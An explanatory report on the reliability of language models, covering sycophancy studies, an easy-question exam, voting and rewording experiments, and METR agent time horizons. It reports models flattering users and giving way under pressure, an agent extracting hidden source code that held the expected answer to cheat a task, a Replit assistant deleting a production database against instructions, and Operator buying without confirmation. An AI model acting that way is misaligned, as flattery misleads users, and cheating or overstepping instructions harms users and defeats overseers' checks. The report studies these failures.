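The scene that the newest OpenAI models failed has no factual answer. A nursing student in her last semester wants to drop out and run an online shop that made $2,000 last month. After the model warns her twice, she asks, "Can you just be happy for me?" All nine OpenAI models from 2026 gave way on both attempts, as did Claude Opus 5.5. Most models that gave way here took back their warning without endorsing the plan. Parikh counts this as giving way but accepts that many readers will find it reasonable.

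In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also measured approval of the user's conduct in eleven models. The table shows how often people and models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, counting only replies that took a clear position.

| Material | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
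| Reddit posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| Descriptions of harmful actions, such as forging a signature | Not measured | 47% |

The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives rates of agreement with the user on the Reddit posts from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effects on 2,405 people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise.

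Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the chatbot. Thumbs-up buttons and A/B tests record these same reactions.

These results are compatible with Parikh's, because a model can refuse to agree that 5 × 9 is 54 and still tell someone who treated a friend badly that they did nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues found a high level of approval in one group of models and didn't measure a trend. Parikh found a downward trend in models giving way to users, mostly in situations with a clear reason not to.

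Some evidence suggests that this kind of flattery has decreased too. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used 20-turn conversations in which a language model played a user with conspiracy theories or delusions. On ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour (including flattery, escalation and support for delusions) as GPT-5. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn. The comparison covers only two models and 14 opening prompts.

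By contrast, a user's opinion of a piece of work seems to influence assistants' feedback more than it used to. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. The comments on the same piece were more positive when the user claimed to like it. Queen and Zou reran the test and found that this effect had become stronger by 2026.

### What training against agreement can cost

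A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on a test of whether it gives way to users, but it would also reject every valid correction. To avoid this, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of an agreeing answer only when the user's belief is false. In the example with a starting rate of 30%, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the raters' bias and brings agreement back to 30%. It does not remove the agreement that the starting model had already learned from ordinary text.

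The repair depends on knowing which beliefs are false. If developers applied the same penalty to every user, a model that would otherwise accept 90% of valid corrections would accept only 54% with β = 5. Software also has to detect agreement, which users and models often express indirectly, and the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models 42,000 factual questions with right or wrong suggestions from the user. Larger models were less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion. In most model families, they were also more likely to accept a right suggestion when their own answer was wrong. Resisting wrong suggestions therefore doesn't have to make a model reject right ones, although the study compared models of different sizes and didn't train any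 against agreement. When both the model and the user were wrong, larger models were no better at finding the right answer.

A developer who measures only how often a model changes its answers under pressure could train the wrong behaviour. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic test, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. Penalising every changed answer would discourage the first model from correcting itself.

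Developers can also lose users by reducing flattery. GPT-5's colder replies drew a backlash after its launch in August 2025, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, according to press reports cited by Kirgis and colleagues.

A successful repair may not last or reach every user. Kirgis and colleagues compared two tests of GPT-5 through the same API endpoint, the address that outside software uses to reach a model. In August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. By early October, the ratio had reversed. Outsiders couldn't see what had caused the improvement, and a later change could just as easily undo it. The October API version also behaved better than GPT-5 on ChatGPT's website, so developers and researchers who test only through the API may underestimate how much harmful behaviour ordinary users encounter.

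### Who should judge the answers?

Sycophancy violates the assumption that somebody notices the failures, because users may report a failure as a success when the model agrees with them. If developers train on those reports, more use gives them more evidence for the wrong behaviour, and the error rate can rise. In Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, by contrast, unreported failures only slow progress, and more use makes up for them.

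For questions with a checkable answer, developers can train a model with an automatic check, which gives it no credit for agreeing that 5 × 9 is 54. Even a small change to the reward model can help. Sharma and colleagues added a conversation to the prompt of Claude 2's reward model, in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. When they used this version to choose the best of several answers, the chosen answers were more truthful than those chosen with the original reward model.

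Advice and praise are harder, because no program can look up the right amount of encouragement. Developers could have people other than the user rate the replies, as the Reddit readers did, or have a language model judge them by written rules. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports moving away from human ratings. But model judges have biases too. For example, they prefer their own output, and Queen and Zou found that this preference had grown stronger. Outside raters may be better for personal conflicts, since they have less reason to take the user's side.

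A better signal also needs enough weight in training. In April 2025, OpenAI already had a signal that restrained sycophancy, but weakened it by adding other signals that users' approval seemed to support.

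## Easy questions asked many times

A program can check that 5 × 9 is 45, so developers can train a model on as many such questions as they like. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models on questions of varying difficulty. The models did better on questions that people found easy, but even larger models with more training on instructions and human feedback made some errors at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

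The title is a little misleading, because the larger models also gave more right answers. But they declined less often, and gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models would have avoided. In a companion document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models they couldn't include, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the examples anecdotal, and all of the models are now at least two years old.

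### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026, is a much stricter test of easy questions. It has 544 prompts that most people can answer, in 136 families of four. One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count the mugs in front with no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word.

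Each family consists of a seed question and three variants that change its wording, objects or layout but keep its logic. A model solves a family only if it answers each of the four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 right answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). This is pass^4 applied to a whole family. The models had no web search and couldn't run code.

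Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, including small, fast ones. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt but solved only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, getting 97.8% of single attempts right and solving 92.4% of families. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon solved 80.5% of families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved 73.7% and the weakest model solved 18.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon had led AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, at the start of the same month, so a model with strong factual recall isn't necessarily consistent.

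Small differences between these scores mean little. With 136 families, chance alone gives Astra's 92.4% a margin of error of four or five percentage points. Scores also depend on how much computation a model uses for each answer, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

The family scores are low partly because a model has 16 chances to fail in each family. If Astra had a 97.8% chance of answering each prompt correctly and its errors were independent, it would solve only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It solved 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. Similarly, the top five as a group, at 97% per answer, would solve about 61% of families if their errors were independent, but they solved 85.8%.

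### Why pictures cause most of the errors

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Pictures accompany 58% of the prompts, so the models failed on these about twice as often as on text alone.

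Kelly and colleagues also found that extra test-time reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols. A likely reason is that the network has to turn a picture into numbers before it can reason about it. If those numbers don't record which mugs are steaming, further reasoning can't recover the information. Letter counting is different, because a model can have learned how its tokens are spelled and can write the letters out. Software that enlarges parts of the picture might help with the mugs, but the exam's ban on code ruled that out.

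More reasoning is therefore the wrong way to fix most of the remaining errors on this exam. Developers would probably have to change how models process pictures or give the models tools for inspecting details.

### Questions that models had already failed

Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that had already caused an error, so the exam doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. In May and June 2026, they put each candidate question four times to each of five models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. They dropped a question if all five models were right every time. They also required that failing a question would look absurd for such a capable model. Even the categories came partly from errors people had shared on social media.

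If one everyday question in 50 were like those in the exam, and Astra never failed on the other 49, its error rate on everyday questions would be about 0.04%, compared with 2.2% on the exam. The exam shows that some easy questions still get unreliable answers, but nobody knows how often users ask such questions.

People don't get every question right either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top five models did better. The raters' figure covers only single attempts, so it doesn't show how many families a person would solve 16 times out of 16.

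Selection also complicates comparisons between older and newer models. The five models of mid-2026 must have been wrong at least 5% of the time on the seeds that survived the selection round, since each of these had caused at least one error in 20 attempts. By November, Astra was wrong only 2.2% of the time on the seeds and their variants. This drop overstates the progress, because some of the earlier errors were bad luck. A question that all five models had a 97% chance of answering correctly would still have caused at least one error 46% of the time (1 − 0.97²⁰). The same models would probably do better on the surviving seeds if they tried again.

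Flash-Lite, a small model, may also have failed some seeds that OpenAI's models could always answer correctly. The difference between older and newer models on this exam therefore overstates how much has been fixed. A fairer comparison would use easy questions chosen without looking at any model's answers.

The newer models' high scores are still encouraging in one respect, since the models must have learned something more general than the answers to particular prompts. Kelly and colleagues wrote new seeds and published only 112 of the 544 prompts, on the day they released the results. Developers of models released before then could hardly have trained on the answers, though they could have trained on the published tests that Queen and Zou reran.

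### When a vote helps

If a model sometimes answers a question correctly, its developer may be able to remove the errors without retraining the model, by taking a majority vote over repeated answers. Whether this works depends on how the errors are distributed across prompts.

Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer to a prompt with probability q, and the right answer otherwise. If it answers five times, independently, the majority is wrong with probability

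10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

This is smaller than q if q is below one half, and larger if q is above one half. The table applies the formula to three imaginary models, each of which gives wrong answers 10% of the time over 100 prompts. The last row assumes a perfect automatic check that picks out a right answer whenever there is one.

| | Every prompt fails 10% of the time | 15 prompts fail two times in three, the rest never | 10 prompts always fail, the rest never |
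|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% wrong | 10% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Majority of five | 0.9% wrong | 11.9% wrong | 10% wrong |
| Five attempts and a perfect check | 0.001% wrong | 2.0% wrong | 10% wrong |

Voting gains a little over one nine when the errors are spread evenly, but nothing when the same ten prompts always fail. When 15 prompts fail two times in three, voting does some harm, because the majority answer is wrong even more often than a single answer. An error survives a vote if it is more common than the right answer, even if it doesn't occur on every attempt.

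In practice, wrong answers often differ from one another, so the most common answer can be right even when most answers are wrong. If a model is shown four mugs and answers "four" 40% of the time, "three" 30% of the time and "five" 30% of the time, "four" will usually win a vote over enough attempts.

Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam fit more than one of these patterns. It failed to solve 7.6% of families, and 2.2% of its answers were wrong. If all of the wrong answers were in those families, about 29% of its answers there were wrong. If every prompt in them failed 29% of the time, always with the same wrong answer, voting over five answers would reduce the error rate in those families to 15%, and Astra's total errors would fall by nearly half. But if half of the prompts failed 58% of the time and the other half never failed, voting would raise the error rate there to 32%.

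Kelly and colleagues found that each of the top five models succeeded within four attempts on every family. They take such results as evidence that the models have the ability but use it inconsistently. But a developer can't tell from this whether voting will work, because a prompt that fails 58% of the time still succeeds at least once in four attempts 89% of the time.

Some random failures are obvious enough to catch without a vote across repeated runs. *Beyond accuracy* describes twelve models that ran an educational assessment task three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. A user can notice such a failure and start again. But someone who tried each model only once might have ranked an unreliable one among the best.

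### The same question in other words

Another weakness of repeated sampling is that it uses the same wording every time, so if the wording causes the error, the votes aren't independent. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on questions about facts and mathematics, rewording each question several times without changing its meaning. They had the software always choose the top-scoring token, so random sampling couldn't explain any differences between the answers.

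Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. But depending on the model and the test, the answers to up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings received conflicting results. Most of these changes do not appear in the average because a gain on one question can cancel a loss on another.

Faghih and colleagues also took the majority result over all wordings of each question, including the original. The table shows how this affected the error rates of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. These rates include questions the model didn't attempt.

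| Test | Errors, average over wordings | Errors, majority vote | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.3% | 6.4% | 38% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 9.5% | 9.1% | 4% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 26.3% | 24.9% | 5% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 62.6% | 61.6% | 2% |

On school mathematics, more than a third of the errors depended on the wording and disappeared in the vote, a gain of 0.2 nines. On the other three tests, nearly all the errors remained. This is expected for obscure facts, since asking again doesn't supply a fact the model lacks. The MATH-500 result is less certain because it comes from only 152 questions, so a difference of 0.4 percentage points amounts to less than one question.

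However, voting hardly ever beat the original wording. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the school mathematics questions right in their original form and 93.6% by majority vote. Voting mostly corrected errors that the rewordings had caused. Those errors may have occurred because the model had seen the published questions in training and did better on wording it recognised, or because some rewordings had changed the meaning. Depending on the test, human checkers agreed that 92% to 98% of the rewordings they examined asked exactly the same thing as the original, so some may have been faulty. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks didn't change their conclusions.

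An error that depends on wording is systematic for a user who always types the same sentence, but it looks random to a company whose thousands of customers phrase the question differently. The company could use software to reword each question several times and combine the answers.

### Small changes to an instruction

Instruction-following is also sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They expanded each prompt into a set of ten related ones and counted a set as solved only if the model satisfied all ten.

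GPT-5 met the requirements of 95.9% of the original prompts but scored about 78% on whole sets, a relative drop of 18.3%. This was the smallest drop among the 46 models tested. The score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, fell by 54.7%, so newer models had become more consistent as well as more accurate.

Wording explains only part of the 18.3%. Some of the related prompts only rephrased the request, but others added an instruction or changed the requirement, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. A model also has ten chances to fail in each set of ten prompts. If errors were independent, a 95.9% success rate on each prompt would mean succeeding on all ten in 66% of sets. GPT-5 did better than that, so its errors were concentrated in certain sets, as Astra's were on Humanity's First Exam.

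A small change in a number can make a model fail. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for texts of many lengths. Changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make it fail on many prompts where it had succeeded. The longer limit is easier to satisfy, so a person who could meet the first would also meet the second.

The most effective remedy tested was rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies and software discards the ones that fail a check. It allowed Qwen3-4B, with about four billion parameters, to overtake the best open model in the study, which had 70 billion. Rejection sampling can succeed where voting fails, because one good reply is enough even if most of the others are bad. Software can check a word limit by counting, but to check an answer about the steaming mugs, it would have to read the picture correctly, which is the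 task the model is failing at.

A developer could also have different models vote, but this helps less when the models make the same mistakes. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that all five models were nearly perfect overall, but on the hardest questions, models from different families gave the same wrong answers. The errors were concentrated in questions about probability and in areas where scientific knowledge is changing. Overlapping training data could explain the agreement, though the study couldn't establish the cause.

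## Long tasks carried out by agents

An agent is a system that lets a language model act over many steps, for example by searching the web, running code and reading the results. Small error rates compound over these steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a task that requires 100 successful steps succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

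### Do errors have to add up?

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this calculation to language models in general. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This probability falls exponentially as n grows, and LeCun concluded that developers couldn't fix the decline without a major redesign.

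The formula treats every error as final. The usual reply is that models can notice and correct their errors. An agent that writes a faulty line of code can run the program, read the error message and rewrite the line. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%. The repairs add only about one step to the task.

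*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, provides some evidence of such correction. Models could submit up to 999 answers to each task, and in half of the runs they were not told whether their answers were right. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs, the share of these runs with a correct answer still rose by 12.7 percentage points after the first submission, and the models tended to keep their correct answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the gain was the same, but models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They could run code on SWE-Bench Pro but had no tools on HealthBench, which may explain why they kept good answers more reliably on SWE-Bench Pro.

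Errors can also make further errors more likely, as they do within a long factual answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn a model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. This required no outside knowledge or planning, so any mistakes were in carrying out the steps. The researchers then varied the number of wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Models, including larger ones, made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones. However, models that reasoned before answering did not, and GPT-5 with reasoning carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

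Sinha and colleagues also worked out how an agent's success rate per step limits the length of the tasks it can complete. If the agent succeeds on each step with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes half of the tasks that are ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps long.

| Success per step | Length of task completed half of the time |
|---|---|
| 98% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
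| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task it can manage, even though the improvement looks minor on a benchmark of single steps. Progress can therefore seem to slow on short tests while it continues on long tasks.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks that agents can complete. Its method, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software. An agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's fitted success rate is 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks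 they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fitted METR's early data. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

2^(−t/H)

where H is its half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. The longest task on which it succeeds with probability s is H × log₂(1/s). For 80% success, this is 0.32 × H, or about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% success, it is about a seventieth.

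Newer figures don't fit this model well. The table uses METR's data file as it appeared in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026. If the chance of failing were constant, the last column, which is calculated from the other two, would be about 3.1 throughout.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
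| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The individual ratios are uncertain. For instance, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. But all six ratios are above 3.1.

Ord had already given up the constant rate by then. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that used a more flexible formula for the success rate:

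exp(−(λt)^k)

The chance of failing is the same in every minute when k = 1, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for the agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon. This is much closer to the figures in the table, even for the four models that METR added after Ord wrote.

A falling failure rate could mean that agents correct their errors, or that agents that get through the early steps have understood the task. It can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. These results make it look as if 28% of attempts fail in the first hour and only about 11% of the remainder fail in each later hour, although each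 task's failure rate is constant.

METR's data do contain such a mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of one and a half to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt therefore had almost no chance of working on about a third of these tasks, even though the success rate at this length was about 50%.

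### The 99% horizon

Many uses require more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimates depend heavily on the choice of curve. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, assuming a constant chance of failing gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while Hamilton's formula with k = 0.6 gives 37 seconds. Ord, who calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", says METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long.

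Using results from 26 models on 228 tasks, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. A model that fails on 3% of half-hour tasks may therefore fail on nearly the same share of two-minute tasks, and shortening tasks within that range would do little to raise its success rate to 99%.

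The choice of curve also affects how quickly reliability is predicted to improve. METR's 50% horizon has been doubling about every 129 days, and its 80% horizon has followed a similar trend. If the chance of failing is constant throughout a task, a tenfold longer horizon cuts the failure rate on short tasks of a fixed length tenfold, which takes about 14 months at this pace. With k = 0.6, the same cut requires a horizon 46 times as long, which takes almost two years. Neither calculation includes a minimum failure rate, but METR's tasks could hardly reveal one of, say, 1%.

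### Can METR still measure the horizon?

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

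The set of 228 tasks that METR (2026) released in January has few that are long enough to test the newest agents. Only five take people 16 hours or more. At release, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take over eight hours.

Agents also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

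When an agent cheats, an automatic check records its failure as a success. Developers who train the agent on that result reward it for cheating, much as training on users' approval rewards flattery. In an earlier report summarised by Metavert, METR judged that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate.

On November 20, 2026, METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than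 people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can run a program to find out whether it works, but it has no similar check for a research idea, so it has less opportunity to correct its mistakes.

### Two studies of reliability with different results

METR's horizons combine two kinds of progress, since an agent can learn to do new tasks or do familiar ones more dependably. Two studies from 2026 tried to measure dependability separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton) found only small improvements in dependability over 24 months of releases. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more dependable on five of six benchmarks, the exception being HealthBench.

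The Princeton study covered 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its twelve measures belong to four groups:

- Consistency: whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of computation
- Robustness: whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
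- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm this does

The measure of consistent outcomes shows best how the two studies differ. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and averaged

(2p − 1)²

over all tasks, where p is the share of successful attempts at a task. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half of the time. McFadyen and colleagues instead calculated the average success rate on the tasks that a model had solved at least twice, and left out the others.

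The table applies both measures to two imaginary agents with 100 tasks. The older agent always solves 30 tasks, solves another 30 in two out of five attempts, and never solves the remaining 40. The newer agent always solves the 60 tasks that the older one solves at least sometimes, solves 30 new ones in three out of five attempts, and never solves the last ten.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
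| Success rate on all tasks | 42% | 78% |
| Consistency of outcomes (Princeton) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Success rate on tasks it can solve (AI Security Institute) | 70% | 87% |

The newer agent is better at everything, but its consistency hasn't changed, because it has mastered some tasks it used to solve inconsistently and begun to solve others inconsistently. An agent that fails a task every time scores higher on consistency than one that solves it four times out of five. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that larger models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to solve a task.

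The Princeton study's overall score also has little room to show some kinds of progress. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, but most models already had nearly the maximum score for coping with failed tools and changed formats. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare disasters, so it doesn't reflect that the newest models broke rules much less often. The models' confidence had also become noticeably more accurate on average.

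The studies also used different tasks. The Princeton study used GAIA, which has 165 tasks involving web pages and files, and 26 simulated customer-service cases from τ-bench. An agent on τ-bench issues refunds and changes bookings, so it can't fix a mistake just by submitting another answer. McFadyen and colleagues gave models very large amounts of computation and counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right. In half of the runs in their main experiment, the model received automated feedback on whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, this feedback raised the gain from repeated submissions from 9.3 to 25.2 percentage points.

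McFadyen and colleagues' results are more relevant to a programmer with a good set of tests, and they show real progress. A company that lets an agent issue refunds should give more weight to the Princeton results, because it gets only one attempt per customer. In those results, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, the models also hadn't become noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, so a user couldn't rely on an agent to flag the answers that need checking.

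### Better agents get longer tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026) estimates that in October, agents used in the company's own research completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The failure rate fell from 77% to 54%, a gain of 0.15 nines in seven months. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

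If these tasks would take a person three hours on average, a success rate of 46% implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours. In May, METR had estimated a horizon of 17 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The models and tasks differ, but METR warns that its tasks are more self-contained than real work and have clearer criteria for success, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

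The pace of improvement may be similar to METR's trend, however. If the chance of failing is constant, OpenAI's figures imply that the horizon nearly doubled between March and October. If k = 0.6, it nearly tripled, which is close to METR's trend. Both calculations assume that researchers gave the agents the same kinds of task in both months. If the October tasks were harder, the agents improved more than these figures suggest.

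People have good reason to give better agents longer tasks, but doing so breaks the assumption of stable use. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, meaning that it completes half of all tasks that long, and users give it 40-minute tasks. If its chance of failing is constant over time, it completes 79% of them. A later version has a horizon of 12 hours, so users give it four-hour tasks and it again completes 79%. About one task in five still fails, although the agent fails only a sixth as often per hour of work. Each failure also wastes more time, and longer work takes longer to check. If users lengthen their tasks faster than the horizon grows, a larger share of tasks will fail even though the agent has improved.

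Users can get more reliable results by dividing a task and checking each part. If an agent's chance of failing is constant over time, an agent with a 12-hour horizon completes a 12-hour task half of the time, but each one-hour part 94% of the time. If a person checks every part and the agent retries each failed part once, the agent completes all 12 parts 96% of the time, assuming the second attempts are independent of the first. In practice, they won't be fully independent, as GPT-5's results show. Some long tasks are also hard to divide, such as debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault.

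Neither checking nor self-correction helps with an action that can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. LeCun's formula applies to such errors because the agent can't correct them afterward. If an agent takes an irreversible wrong step once in 10,000 steps, a task of 100 steps has a 1% chance of containing one, and a task of 1,000 steps has an almost 10% chance. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping backups and by having ordinary software, rather than the model, block deletions and payments until a person approves them.

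## Repeated rounds of repair, and repairs that break something else

A few experiments have isolated the effect of the repair cycle by repeating it on a single model. Each round helped, but usually by less than the one before. Comparing released models can't isolate this effect, because developers also change a model's size, data and design between versions.

### Twenty rounds of fooling a classifier

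In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds of trying to fool a language classifier and then retraining it. The classifier only chooses between fixed labels, so it isn't a generative model. It was given one of ten paragraphs and a sentence, and had to decide whether the sentence followed from the paragraph. In each round, paid workers wrote 550 sentences and earned a bonus for each one that fooled the classifier but not the human checkers. The researchers then retrained the classifier on all the sentences collected so far.

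Two other groups wrote the same number of sentences. One tried to fool the original classifier, which never changed, and the other wrote ordinary sentences without seeing a classifier's answers. For the final test, experts wrote about 1,000 new sentences on the same ten paragraphs, without trying to fool any model.

Training on ordinary sentences worked best for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on its own successive failures was ahead. It got 84.4% of its answers right and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, a gain of 0.13 nines, but its training sentences cost about twice as much each. Its progress was levelling off, and it still made more than twice as many errors as people, who got 93.2% right.

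The repairs also did little beyond the ten paragraphs. The workers had corrected many errors about Michael Faraday's relatives and the spread of yellow fever, but on two established tests with other texts, the retrained classifiers judged what follows from a text about as well as the original did.

### The same cycle on a language model

In *LoopTool*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) tried the cycle on a generative model, Qwen3-8B, to improve its tool calls. These are short pieces of text that tell other software what to do, such as look up the weather in a city. The first round used general examples. After each round, software collected the calls that Qwen3-8B had got wrong. A larger model checked whether Qwen3-8B or the answer key was at fault, and wrote variations of the failures for the next round.

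| Stage | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.2% | |
| Round 1, general examples | 71.2% | 6.0 |
| Round 2, aimed at failures | 73.0% | 1.8 |
| Round 3, aimed at failures | 74.3% | 1.3 |
| Round 4, aimed at failures | 74.9% | 0.6 |

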